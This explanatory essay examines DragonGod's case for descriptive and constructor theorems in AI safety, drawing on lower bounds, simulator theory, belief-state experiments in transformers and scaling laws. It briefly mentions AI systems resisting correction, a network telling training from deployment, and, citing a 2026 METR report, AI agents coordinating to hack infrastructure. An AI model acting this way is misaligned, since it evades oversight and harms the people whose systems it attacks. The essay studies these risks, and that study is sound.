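Three items can be in six different orders. Comparing two items has two possible results, so two comparisons have at most four combinations of results. With six orders and only four combinations, at least two orders must look the same to the sorting procedure. It will rearrange them in the same way and get at least one of them wrong. It therefore needs a third comparison. In general, n items have n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orders, and k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k of them, so a procedure that always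 works needs

2^k ≥ n!

Ten items have 3,628,800 orders. Since 2^21 is 2,097,152 and 2^22 is 4,194,304, every procedure needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case.

This argument holds for any computer, any programming language and any programmer, however ingenious. DragonGod wanted similarly general safety results, which would still hold if developers changed how they design and train AI.

The bound does assume that the procedure learns about the order only by comparing items. A teacher who sorts exam scripts by dropping each one on a pile for its mark makes no comparisons, so the bound doesn't apply to her method. The bound also doesn't provide a method. There is a way to sort ten items in 22 comparisons, but someone had to invent it. For twelve items the bound is 29, but the best possible procedure needs 30.

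DragonGod conceded that sorting is an unusually favourable case, because for many interesting problems nobody has proved a lower bound close to the best known method. His comparable example about safety was weaker still. Some researchers believe that an expected utility maximiser will naturally resist correction, and he presented this as a kind of impossibility theorem, but added in a footnote that another researcher, Jessica Taylor, had told him it was more of an intuition.

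The analogy also fits awkwardly with the claim that theory must start from facts about our universe, since the sorting bound is true in every universe. DragonGod seems to have sensed this, and in other notes he pointed out that people routinely solve particular cases of problems that are intractable in the worst case. He wanted a measure of difficulty that accounted for which cases come up, how much they matter, and whether an approximate answer would do. Such a measure would depend on the world, and theorems about it would be closer to what his argument requires.

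### Constructor theorems and artifact theorems

Wentworth's selection theorems were about agents. DragonGod wanted to extend them to every product of an optimisation process, which he called an artifact. His examples were the human brain, trained neural networks, the sorting program quicksort, and the number 1.41421356237, an approximation to the square root of 2 that Newton's method produces. He proposed two kinds of theorem:

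- A constructor theorem goes from the objective to the product: any process that selects for objective O, among a given set of possible systems, produces one with property Q.
- An artifact theorem goes from the product to the objective: any process that produced a system of type A was selecting for an objective of type O.

Newton's method shows that proving what a procedure will do can be easier than inferring its objective from its result. Take any positive number x, replace it with the average of x and 2/x, and repeat. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216. Mathematicians can prove that it approaches √2 from any positive starting point, which is a small constructor theorem. But someone who finds only the number 1.41421356237 might suppose that the writer wanted a number whose square is 2, the diagonal of a unit square, or the combination to a safe. Armstrong and Mindermann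 found the same ambiguity in human behaviour. DragonGod asked only for the class of problems that the objective belongs to, which is a more realistic aim.

A constructor theorem can turn description into construction because a builder can use it in reverse. The gamblers who bet on a biased coin are a convenient example, though not one of DragonGod's. If the coin comes up heads with probability p and everybody bets on the same tosses, the money ends up with those who stake a fraction

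f = 2p − 1

of what they have each time, which is 20% when p is 0.6. An observer can use this formula to predict how the survivors bet. Suppose instead that a builder wants a cautious program that stakes 10%. She solves for p:

p = (1 + f) / 2 = 0.55

The builder then lets thousands of randomly generated programs bet on a coin that comes up heads 55% of the time, and after enough tosses she keeps the richest. The formula is the same in both cases, and it is useful to her because she can set p.

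She still has to find out what she has bred. One program might always stake 10%, while another estimates the chance of heads, p, and stakes 2p − 1. The two do equally well on her coin, so selection can't separate them. If she moves the winner to a coin with a 60% chance of heads, the first program will still stake 10%, but the second will stake 20%. Her theorem covers only the coin she used. She could vary the coin during selection, but she would then need a theorem about that process. Varying the coin would also favour the program that adjusts its stake, which isn't the one she wanted.

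DragonGod listed the questions he wanted a descriptive theory to answer about each property that matters for safety, such as having goals, accepting correction or deceiving its trainers:

- How likely is the property to appear if nobody selects for it, and in what form?
- Does ordinary training select for it?
- What kinds of training would select for it, or against it?
- How much performance would that cost?

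All of these are questions about how things are, but an answer to the third is also an instruction to a builder.

To get general answers, he assumed that two optimisation processes are equivalent for his purposes if they have the same objective, set of possible systems and power. He admitted that he hadn't yet worked out what counts as an optimisation process. *The ground of optimization* defines it as a system that tends to move from a broad range of starting points to a small set of target states, even when disturbed on the way. Newton's method qualifies because an arithmetic error only delays it. But *Optimisation* distinguishes selective optimisers, such as evolution and network training, from predictive ones, such as a hacker looking for a way into a secure system, and warns that they behave differently.

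In Wentworth's dial example, the engineer and evolution have the same objective and the same 1,000 positions to choose from, but they settle on different ones. Running evolution for longer wouldn't change this, because copying errors would keep driving the population away from the narrow peak. Constructor theorems will therefore have to specify the process as well as the objective. A builder who trains neural networks needs theorems about that kind of training, and she may have to replace them when the method changes. This dependence on the method removes part of what attracted DragonGod to the analogy with complexity theory.

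Explanations based on selection can also be too easy to produce. DragonGod argued that animals value play, friendship and their young because these helped their ancestors to reproduce. A commenter objected that stories about selection often prove too much, and DragonGod agreed that he had explained these values after the fact. Builders need predictions, and to predict these values he would have needed to know more about how evolution works.

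### Could there be such a theory?

In *Realism about Rationality* (2018), Richard Ngo questioned a mindset common on LessWrong, that simple and powerful theoretical frameworks can describe rationality, or intelligence in general. He thought intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness than like momentum. The momentum of anything from a tennis ball to a planet is its mass times its velocity. We can also define a rabbit's fitness, for example as its expected number of descendants, but no short formula gives this number from a description of the rabbit. It depends on the rabbit's teeth, fur and parasites, on the weather, and on the local foxes. If Ngo is right, a system's intelligence may depend on thousands of details that have little in common.

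Vanessa Kosoy, one of the researchers behind infra-Bayesianism, replied that biologists study evolution with mathematical models all the time. Fitness is a less precise concept than momentum, but these models are still useful, as are economists' models of demand. In population genetics, for example, a new mutation that gives its carriers 1% more offspring has about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population. This holds whether the mutation improves a rabbit's teeth or its fur, so a theory can make correct predictions while leaving out such details.

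Abram Demski accepted more of Ngo's picture. He thought that he and his colleagues at MIRI saw rationality as more like fitness than momentum, but that their reasons for studying it didn't depend much on which it resembled. Biologists consider fitness an important subject without first settling how real it is.

These replies show that a messy subject can have a mathematical theory, but they don't show that intelligence has one. *Trying to deconfuse some core AI x-risk problems* presents the boldest version of the view Ngo criticised and calls it "Lawfulness". On this view, systems are capable exactly to the degree that they embody logic, probability theory, expected utility theory and decision theory, whether or not we call them agents. The piece calls for someone to state these properties precisely and show, at least in a toy setting, that capable systems must have them.

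DragonGod's argument doesn't need such a strong claim, and he didn't believe it. He suspected that general intelligence combines many narrower methods, and that no simple theory of it follows from computer science. A constructor theorem only has to connect an objective with one property of the product. It could be true even if nobody ever explains what makes the product intelligent. Ngo's doubt is a bigger problem for people who hope to derive a whole design from a few principles.

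### As exact as physics, or as rough as economics?

MacDermott had left this question open. When he asked whether useful general models of agents were possible at all, DragonGod answered that they were, and that he expected them to help much more than normative theories in designing effective systems. DragonGod didn't say how exact the models would be.

A rough theory can certainly guide construction. Animal breeders use an equation for how a trait responds to selection:

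average of offspring = average of flock + h² × (average of chosen parents − average of flock)

where h² is the heritability, the share of the variation between animals that offspring reliably inherit. If chickens weigh 2,000 grams on average, the chosen parents average 2,300 and the heritability is 0.3, the next generation should average about 2,090 grams. The equation isn't exact, and breeders have to measure the heritability again as the flock changes, but they can use it to plan. It also omits everything except weight. Breeders who selected chickens for fast growth got birds with weak legs and heart trouble as well. Someone who selected an AI for one safety property with a theory this rough could be in a similar position, except that she might not be able to inspect the result as easily as a chicken's legs.

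How exact the theory must be therefore depends on what mistakes would cost. A theorem about safety has the form

if X, then this system is safe

where X is everything the theorem assumes. The theorem guarantees that the system is at least as likely to be safe as X is to be true. If X consists of ten independent assumptions and the builder is 99% sure of each, she can be only 0.99^10, or about 90%, sure of X. The system may still be safe if an assumption fails, but she can't learn that from the theorem. For a prototype under close supervision, 90% might be enough, but for a system that could cause a catastrophe it would not be.

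In the discussion of *Why Theorems? A Brief Defence*, the commenter harfe drew a different lesson, that confidence in an assumption matters rather than proof of it. He would be happy to switch on an AI that was safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has proved the conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but computers have checked it for an enormous range of numbers. Harfe also thought that a false assumption can be good enough. A proof that a program would accept correction in a world that obeyed Newton's laws could be strong evidence about our world, which obeys quantum mechanics. This is plausible when the false assumption has little bearing on the conclusion, as physics has little bearing on how a program behaves. It would be less plausible if the proof assumed that the people training the AI never made mistakes.

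### From the limit to a real system

Many of the theorems DragonGod hoped for concern what happens as optimisation continues without end. He preferred them because it is often easier to prove where a process is heading than where it will be at a given moment, and because he thought a property that appears in the limit should become more reliable as systems grow. Developers usually worry that a safety measure will instead stop working as the system becomes more capable.

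The second reason doesn't follow from a limit alone. Newton's method approaches √2 from any positive starting point, but from 0.001 its first step goes to about 1,000. Each of the next several steps roughly halves the number, and the method takes ten steps in all to get closer to √2 than 0.001 is. Someone who knew only the limit and watched the first few steps would be badly misled. A property of AI systems could similarly get weaker with scale for years before it got stronger.

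To know how long a method will take to get close to its limit, a builder needs a theorem about its rate of convergence. When Newton's method is used to compute a square root, an estimate x that is off by d is followed by one that is off by d²/(2x). Once the error is small, each step therefore roughly doubles the number of correct digits. Complexity theorists can often ignore constants because they usually turn out to be moderate. Nobody knows whether the constants in theorems about safety would be moderate too. For logical induction, a builder can't even calculate how long she would have to wait for it to get close to its limit.

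Real training can also be a different kind of process from the one the mathematics describes. In the comments on the defence of theorems, one critic imagined a team that had used differential equations to prove that its training method would produce an AI that accepts correction. The equations assumed infinitely small steps, but real training takes steps of finite size. In the critic's scenario, training at one point went down the wrong side of a ridge, so the finished AI killed everyone.

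For example, suppose training adjusts a single number x to reduce the error (x² − 1)², which is zero at 1 and at −1. The slope is 4x(x² − 1), and each step moves x downhill by the slope times a step size. From x = 2, infinitely small steps lead to 1. With a step size of 0.1, the slope of 24 moves x by 2.4, to −0.4, and later steps take it to −1. If 1 stands for a system that accepts correction and −1 for one that resists it, training can produce a system that resists correction despite a valid proof that infinitely small steps lead to one that accepts it.

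DragonGod replied that a theorem is badly chosen if its assumptions don't fit reality. He wanted theorists to begin with simple results from minimal assumptions, check them by experiment, and only then build more ambitious ones. That works for the step size, because one can prove a theorem about small but finite steps, and a step size of 0.01 does lead from 2 to 1. But the critic also had in mind mishaps such as stray bit flips in the computer's memory, or contractors who forget to use some training environments at the right stage and quietly add them later. No list of assumptions will cover every such mistake, so a builder would still have to monitor the training and test the product.

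### Why not rely on experiments?

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests of a system and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, she would have only about a 5% chance of this result, so the rate is probably lower. But if people use the system a million times a day, it might still fail hundreds of times daily. The results also apply only to this system under similar conditions.

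DragonGod wanted arguments for safety that would still hold when a system became more capable or faced situations unlike its training, and that would extend to any systems it built itself. He also wanted them to deserve very high confidence, because one failure might be fatal. A theorem can meet all these requirements if its assumptions are true, though he acknowledged that this condition is not trivial. He also accepted that theorems matter less if AI improves gradually, because researchers can then learn from each generation before the next arrives. He expected gradual progress, but thought that most of the danger lay in the possibility of a sudden jump, which would leave little time to experiment.

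One critic drew the opposite conclusion from the same premises. If our chances are poor when we get only one attempt, he wrote, we should work on getting more attempts. He thought that something would always happen that the theorists had missed. DragonGod answered that data should refine theories, not replace them, and the critic agreed completely. They still disagreed about where to put the effort. DragonGod wanted to test theories about selection by looking inside trained networks for the structures that the theories predict.

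Another commenter doubted that careful theorists would win a race. He compared Ethereum and Cardano, two systems for digital currency and contracts. Ethereum's developers moved fast, and its users lost hundreds of millions of dollars to hackers, while Cardano's developers emphasised formal proof. Ethereum was still far more successful, though the commenter noted that it had also come first. DragonGod admitted that his plan sounded like Cardano's. He called it perhaps a pessimistic bet, but worth making because it wouldn't fail for the same reasons as other people's plans.

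Theorems are also hard to rely on when preparing for a sudden jump, because the evidence for their assumptions comes from existing systems, and a very different system might be the first to violate them. For instance, a theorem might assume that a network can't tell training from real use. Experiments on weak networks may support this assumption until a stronger network learns the difference. The best reply is to make assumptions about the training process instead of the system it produces. The developer controls the objective, the data and the step size, and can check them however strange the resulting system is. Constructor theorems make assumptions of this kind, so they suit the purpose better than theorems that begin with a finished system's preferences or abilities. But their proofs must derive the safety property from the training process, which makes these theorems much harder to find.

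Harfe thought researchers had no idea yet what kind of theorem they wanted, and that stating the right one would probably be harder than proving it. DragonGod strongly disagreed, and said he had a good idea of what he would look for over the next few years. He added that he had not yet formulated any of these theorems and first needed to learn more mathematics.

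## Should the theory be about agents or about all intelligent systems?

In 2023, DragonGod proposed calling the subject "foundations of intelligent systems" instead of "agent foundations". An intelligent system is any system that performs well on a wide range of cognitive tasks. He worried that a theory that assumes agents might not apply to the systems that will matter most. He hoped for theorems that would cover every product of an optimisation process, whether or not it pursues goals.

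He had in mind the language models of the time. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in existing text. The result is called a base model. DragonGod thought that the most powerful AI systems of 2023, which developers made from base models, didn't fit the idea of an agent well, and that their successors probably wouldn't either. He had other reasons too:

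- Thinking can largely be separated from wanting, so a system could be very intelligent without having goals of its own.
- Advanced AI might consist of many specialised services working together, as the researcher Eric Drexler had proposed, instead of one agent.
- People working with AI tools might be able to compete with superhuman agents.
- He didn't want anyone to build highly autonomous agents, because he thought AI should extend human abilities and not replace people.

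His dislike of autonomous agents is a reason not to build them, but it doesn't justify leaving them out of a theory, since other people may build them anyway. His list of research for the renamed field included *Discovering Agents* and *Embedded Agency*, so he was proposing to widen the subject while keeping agents in it.

### Language models as simulators

DragonGod's view of base models drew heavily on *Simulators*, a September 2022 forum post by a writer called janus. *Janus' Simulators*, an essay about the post, says that writers on AI safety spent the 2010s arguing over which imagined design would be safest. The candidates included an oracle that answers questions and a genie that carries out orders. Janus argued that language models were none of these.

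Janus compared a language model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a falling stone and a woman walking to work, but only the woman has a goal. To write text with a base model, a program picks a token according to the model's predictions, adds it to the text, and repeats. The text may describe a detective who wants to catch a thief. In janus's terms, the model is the simulator, the detective is a simulacrum, and the detective's goals are not the model's.

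Suppose a base model continues the record of a chess game between two strong players. It will tend to write good moves for both sides, so a goal about who wins can't explain its output. If the players are beginners, a good predictor will write beginners' mistakes. By contrast, we can predict the moves of AlphaGo's network by assuming that its goal is to win.

The training of base models also gives little reason to expect such a goal. The training text already exists, so the model's predictions can't change what comes next, and training can't reward the model for steering the text towards a particular outcome. But a character the model simulates can still pursue goals, and its plans can have real effects if the program running the model can send emails.

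### What a good predictor keeps track of

The simulator view is informal and doesn't describe what goes on inside the network. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tests a formal theory that does, without assuming the network has goals. The theory is about systems that predict the output of a hidden Markov process, which has a hidden state that changes at random and produces a token at each step. The predictor sees only the tokens.

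Their main example is a process with three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then prints the letter of its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

An ideal predictor knows these rules but not the current state, so it keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the letters so far. When the process prints a letter x, Bayes' rule gives

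new belief in state j ∝ Σᵢ (old belief in state i) × P(the process moves to j and prints x, given that it is in i)

where ∝ means that we scale the results so that they add up to 1. If the predictor starts with a belief of one third in each state and sees an A, its beliefs become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. The table shows what happens if the next letter is B.

| State | Probability after the move | Chance of printing B | Product | New belief |
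|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.773 | 0.075 | 0.058 | 0.355 |
| B | 0.114 | 0.85 | 0.097 | 0.593 |
| C | 0.114 | 0.075 | 0.009 | 0.052 |

Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. If we plot the belief after every possible sequence of letters, the points form a fractal, a figure whose parts resemble the whole, because the same three updates apply repeatedly. The theory predicts that a network trained on the letters will contain this figure.

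Shai and colleagues tested this on a small transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. For each token, a transformer passes a list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it. This list is called the residual stream, and in their network it had 64 numbers. The test went as follows:

1. They trained the network to predict the next letter, without showing it the hidden states.
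2. They gave it every possible input and recorded the 64 numbers in the final layer.
3. They calculated the ideal belief for each input.
4. They used linear regression to find the formula that best estimates the three beliefs from weighted sums of the 64 numbers.

The estimates reproduced the fractal. A formula fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%, so the match was not just because 64 numbers can fit almost anything. When the researchers paired the inputs with the wrong beliefs, the estimates all collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

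In this process the belief state and the probabilities of the next letter determine each other, so the network might only have been storing those probabilities. In other processes, two observers can make the same prediction about the next letter but have different beliefs. For example, suppose a process prints 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point and sees 0 then 1 knows that the next bit is random and the one after it is 0. Someone who instead sees 1 then 0 also thinks the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but gives only a 25% chance that the bit after that is 0.

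Shai and colleagues therefore trained another network on a process that prints two random bits, followed by a 1 if they differ and a 0 if they match. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the ideal beliefs, with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit), but poorly matched the distances between next-token predictions, with an R² of 0.31. The network had kept information that it would need only later. This information was spread across the layers, with no single layer containing all of it.

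The theory uses a norm, ideal Bayesian prediction, to describe trained networks, assuming that training brings them close to the ideal. Another researcher had built a transformer by hand that solves the two-bit task perfectly without storing the beliefs in this linear form. The experiment therefore revealed something about trained networks that does not follow from good prediction alone. It also went further than Richens and colleagues' experiment on world models, because its networks had no explicit model built into them.

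### From toy processes to language models

The 2024 experiments used processes with at most five hidden states, and they didn't show that the networks used the beliefs to make their predictions. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) began to explain how they might. Bayes' rule updates beliefs one token at a time, but a transformer processes tokens in parallel. It therefore carries out a constrained version of the update through attention, which combines information from different positions in the text.

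Another problem is the size of the beliefs an ideal predictor must track. If a process has five independent parts with three states each, it has 3⁵ = 243 joint states, and a belief about them takes 242 numbers to specify. A predictor that tracks each part separately needs only 5 × 2 = 10. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on such a process, with the five outputs combined into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Just 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the network's activations. When some tokens were replaced with random ones, so that tracking the parts separately lost information, networks still tracked them separately early in training and added dimensions only later. The theory of ideal prediction doesn't explain this tendency, which comes from how networks learn.

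Large language models seem to track beliefs too. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six publicly available models series of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. They could estimate the ideal beliefs from the models' activations with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. When they replaced the beliefs with those for a different series, the models' predictions changed to match, but inserting random beliefs didn't do this. This is evidence that the models use the beliefs. However, the researchers had chosen processes that the models predict well, and they couldn't rule out that the effect came only from the part of the belief that determines the next token.

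The evidence from ordinary text is weaker, because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a known hidden state to generated text. He had a language model write while he pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A small network trained on this text tracked the active direction with an R² of 0.49. But a network trained on text where the direction could jump anywhere reached 0.41, so most of the 0.49 came from recognising each direction, and little from learning which directions could follow it. The first network's average activations gave better evidence that it had learned the ring, because the true order fitted them best out of all 2,520 possible circular orders.

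Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for beliefs that nobody had planted in Google's Gemma-2-9B and found 13 groups of features that might encode a belief about three or more states. In five of these, the mixture predicted the next token better than any single feature did. One of the five, which seemed to track whether the text was in the first, second or third person, also let him steer what the model wrote. Its steering score was 0.42, but a randomly chosen group scored 0.36, and Levinson called his findings preliminary.

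The theory can also describe agents that a predictor observes. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues trained transformers on records of agents responding to one another. An agent here is just a machine with memory that turns inputs into outputs, and it needn't have a goal. The networks kept a separate belief about each agent's hidden state. Replacing one of these beliefs moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to those that fit the new belief. This is close to a formal version of the simulator view, since a network can represent several agents without being any of them.

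Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any process that produces two series of tokens can be described as two such agents responding to each other. Being able to describe a process this way is therefore not evidence that the agents exist. The description becomes informative when it is much shorter than the alternative. For example, if five agents pass messages around a circle, representing their beliefs separately takes at most 40 numbers, while representing them as one joint belief takes up to 59,048.

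### The case for putting agents at the centre

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that researchers should pay more attention to agents. Reinforcement learning, the study of how systems can learn from rewards, has a standard model of an environment but not of an agent. The environment model is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and the agent's action. Learning algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, are only examples of how an agent might work. Without a general model, researchers struggle to say exactly where an agent ends and its environment begins, or what makes an agent "model-based". The paper proposes looking for such a model, and for general laws of agents if there are any.

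Abel and colleagues also criticised treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop, and suggested studying agents that keep adapting. The remaining dogma is that every goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards. Other researchers had shown that this is true only of preferences that satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth about timing. A designer who writes down a reward function therefore rules out incomplete preferences, such as those of someone who can't compare a walk on the beach with breakfast. So the agents that Abel and colleagues want to study don't have to be expected utility maximisers, and DragonGod's objections to coherence theorems don't apply to them.

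A theory of all intelligent systems covers more than a theory of agents, but it lets us prove less about each system. Suppose two gamblers have watched the process with three hidden states print A and then B, and must guess the current state. Both assign probability 0.355 to A and 0.593 to B. One wins £1 for any correct guess, so she should say B. The other wins £2 for correctly guessing A and £1 for correctly guessing another state, so she should say A, which is worth £0.71 on average against £0.59 for B. We can use the theory of belief states to work out what both gamblers should believe, but we can't predict their guesses without knowing what each wants.

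Many questions about safety, such as whether a system would resist being switched off, depend on the system's goals as well as its beliefs. But an agent that sees only part of its environment also needs beliefs about the rest, so a theory of agents could add goals to the theory of prediction.

### Language models that act

The 2023 argument relied on language models that mostly predicted text. Developers now also train them extensively with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. The model's output affects what it sees next and how much reward it gets. Training can therefore favour steering events towards an outcome, which wasn't possible when the model was predicting text that had already been written.

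The behaviour of these systems has changed accordingly. Ehrlich and colleagues mention AI agents that coordinated to break into digital infrastructure, citing a 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The report describes how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

This behaviour would be hard to explain without saying what the systems were trying to achieve, so they count as agents. DragonGod's observation that the leading systems don't fit the idea of an agent is therefore out of date as a claim about behaviour, and a theory that ignored agents would miss some of the most important systems.

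It is less clear what goals the networks themselves have. Agents that work together to break into a system are pursuing a goal, but this doesn't show whether the networks store that goal permanently or get it from the task. A defender of the simulator view could say that reinforcement learning has made the networks very good at simulating one determined character. If so, instructing the networks to simulate a different character should remove the goal, whereas a goal that belongs to the networks should remain.

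Researchers have begun to look inside networks for goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports on a language model that had to reach a target square on a grid. Its activations contained a rough map of its own position and the target's, and its moves mostly fitted this map. When the model reasoned before moving, its activations came to hold less information about the map and more about the next move. This shows that a model can represent a goal set by the experimenters, but not that it has one of its own. There may not even be a separate goal to find, because, as *Orthogonality is Expensive* points out, reinforcement learning often produces a network that has learned directly which actions lead to reward, without separate parts for its world model, values and planning.

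DragonGod still distinguishes thinking from wanting. In late October 2026 he wrote that AI systems were already superhuman programmers and mathematicians. He expected that scaling up existing techniques could produce AI powerful enough to transform the economy or disempower humanity, even if nobody built a fully autonomous model with "independent drives" like a person's. The hacking incident is compatible with this view, but it also shows that the distinction offers limited reassurance, because the agents broke into computer systems together even if they had no lasting drives and were only pursuing a goal suggested by their task.

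## Has describing intelligent systems helped anyone to build them?

DragonGod's argument works only if descriptions of intelligent systems yield ways of building them. A commenter on MacDermott's post, leogao, linked to a paper that distinguishes between building an agent from the ground up and predicting roughly what agents will do. According to MacDermott's summary, the paper treats prediction as a much stronger version of building, because it requires understanding all agents rather than just one.

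A theory that predicts how a given design will behave may not be enough to build a machine that behaves as intended. In principle, a builder could list possible designs, predict what each would do, and pick one that does what she wants. But for any real machine the list is far too long, so she has to work backwards from the behaviour to the design. That can be much harder than predicting behaviour from a design, just as factoring the product of two large primes is much harder than multiplying them.

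MacDermott replied with a comparison to chess. He argued that describing intelligent systems and building them need different kinds of understanding, especially if the goal is to build an ideal agent. Someone who studies a thousand games might notice that a chess program tends to exchange queens early. This helps to predict the program's play, but someone writing a perfect program needs to know when exchanging queens is the best move.

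The paper's argument is about what would be possible with unlimited search, and MacDermott's is about what a person would learn. Neither argument settles whether descriptions help builders in practice, but there are some cases to look at.

### From a cat's brain to an artificial network

In 1958 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of a cat. According to *The life of the cortical column*, the cells did not respond to spots of light. After several hours, the researchers put a glass slide with a black dot on it into their instrument, and a cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the edge of the slide, not the dot.

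Hubel and Wiesel found that some cells, which they called simple, respond to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Others, which they called complex, respond to an edge at that angle anywhere in a larger area. *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* describes the wiring they proposed. In this wiring, a simple cell combines signals from several cells, each of which responds to one small spot along a line. A complex cell combines signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle.

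In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) turned this scheme into a computer program for recognising patterns. Its layers alternate between two kinds of artificial cell. An S-cell detects a feature, such as a vertical stroke, in one small patch of the image. A C-cell takes input from several S-cells that detect the same feature in neighbouring patches, and responds if any of them does. If the stroke moves slightly to the right, a different S-cell responds, but the same C-cell still responds. After Fukushima had repeatedly shown the network a set of patterns, each pattern activated just one C-cell in the last layer, and he reported that moving the pattern did not change which cell responded.

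S-cells that detect the same feature share the same connection strengths. An image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 9,604 overlapping patches of 3 by 3, so a detector with its own strengths for each patch would require 86,436 of them in total, while sharing reduces this to 9. The neocognitron inspired convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition for years and are still in use.

Fukushima's network is a clear case of description leading to design, but the description was a wiring diagram of the cat's cortex that followed from an accidental discovery, not a formal theory. The diagram also left out how the connections form, so Fukushima had to supply a learning rule himself, and later builders replaced it with a better one. The network would have recognised the same patterns even if the diagram had been wrong about the cat's cortex.

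### Predicting a network's errors from its size

Scaling laws are closer to what DragonGod wanted, because they are mathematical and describe what a training process produces. A developer who trains a language model on a fixed budget can choose a large network and little text, or a smaller network and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best balance. One of their three methods was to fit this formula to the results:

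L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. A loss of 2 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 13.5%. N is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which isn't zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed amount of computation fixes the product of N and D.

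Developers had been following an earlier law, which implied that with ten times as much computing they should train a network 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that network size and amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments' use of the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have.

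DeepMind's largest model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and did better in 51 of the subjects. It also needed less computing to run.

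Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, showed that the constants in the formula were wrong. They reconstructed 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again:

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Corrected fit | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2,085.4 | 0.3658 |

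The original program averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it had found the best fit. As a result, the published margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that the original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit implies about 20, which agrees with the other two methods and with how Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla.

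We can use the corrected formula to see how much each mistake mattered. With the original fit, the best model for Gopher's computing budget had 40 billion parameters, which leaves enough computing to train it on 2.4 trillion tokens.

| Model | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Best model under the faulty fit | 0.099 | 0.062 | 1.978 |

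Relying on the faulty fit would have wasted almost no computing, because the loss changes slowly near its minimum. Following the earlier law wasted much more, since a well-proportioned model could have matched Gopher's loss with less than half the computing. A description can therefore be wrong in its details and still be a good guide, but a builder who trusts a badly wrong one may waste a lot of computing.

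### Scaling laws in 2025 and 2026

As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, training on 20 tokens per parameter only minimises the loss for a given training budget. Developers who expect many people to use a model now often train a smaller one on far more text, because it will be cheaper to run.

They also use scaling laws to compare designs. In *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), researchers at Tencent used 446 experiments to derive the best proportions for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Before Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it evaluated a new training recipe by fitting a scaling law to a series of small models. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta reported that the recipe needed less than a tenth of the computing that its previous model had needed to reach the same capabilities.

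Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a similar law for reinforcement learning. They modelled the share of problems a model solves after an amount of computing C as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting level, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computing needed to get halfway to the ceiling, and B determines how steep the curve is. Suppose two recipes both start at 0.2 and have B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.5 and gets halfway in 1,000 hours of processor time, while the second has a ceiling of 0.6 and takes 4,000 hours. After 1,000 hours the first is ahead, by 0.35 to 0.28. After 16,000 hours it is behind, by 0.48 to 0.52. A developer who compared only short runs would choose the wrong recipe, but one who fitted the curves could choose the right one.

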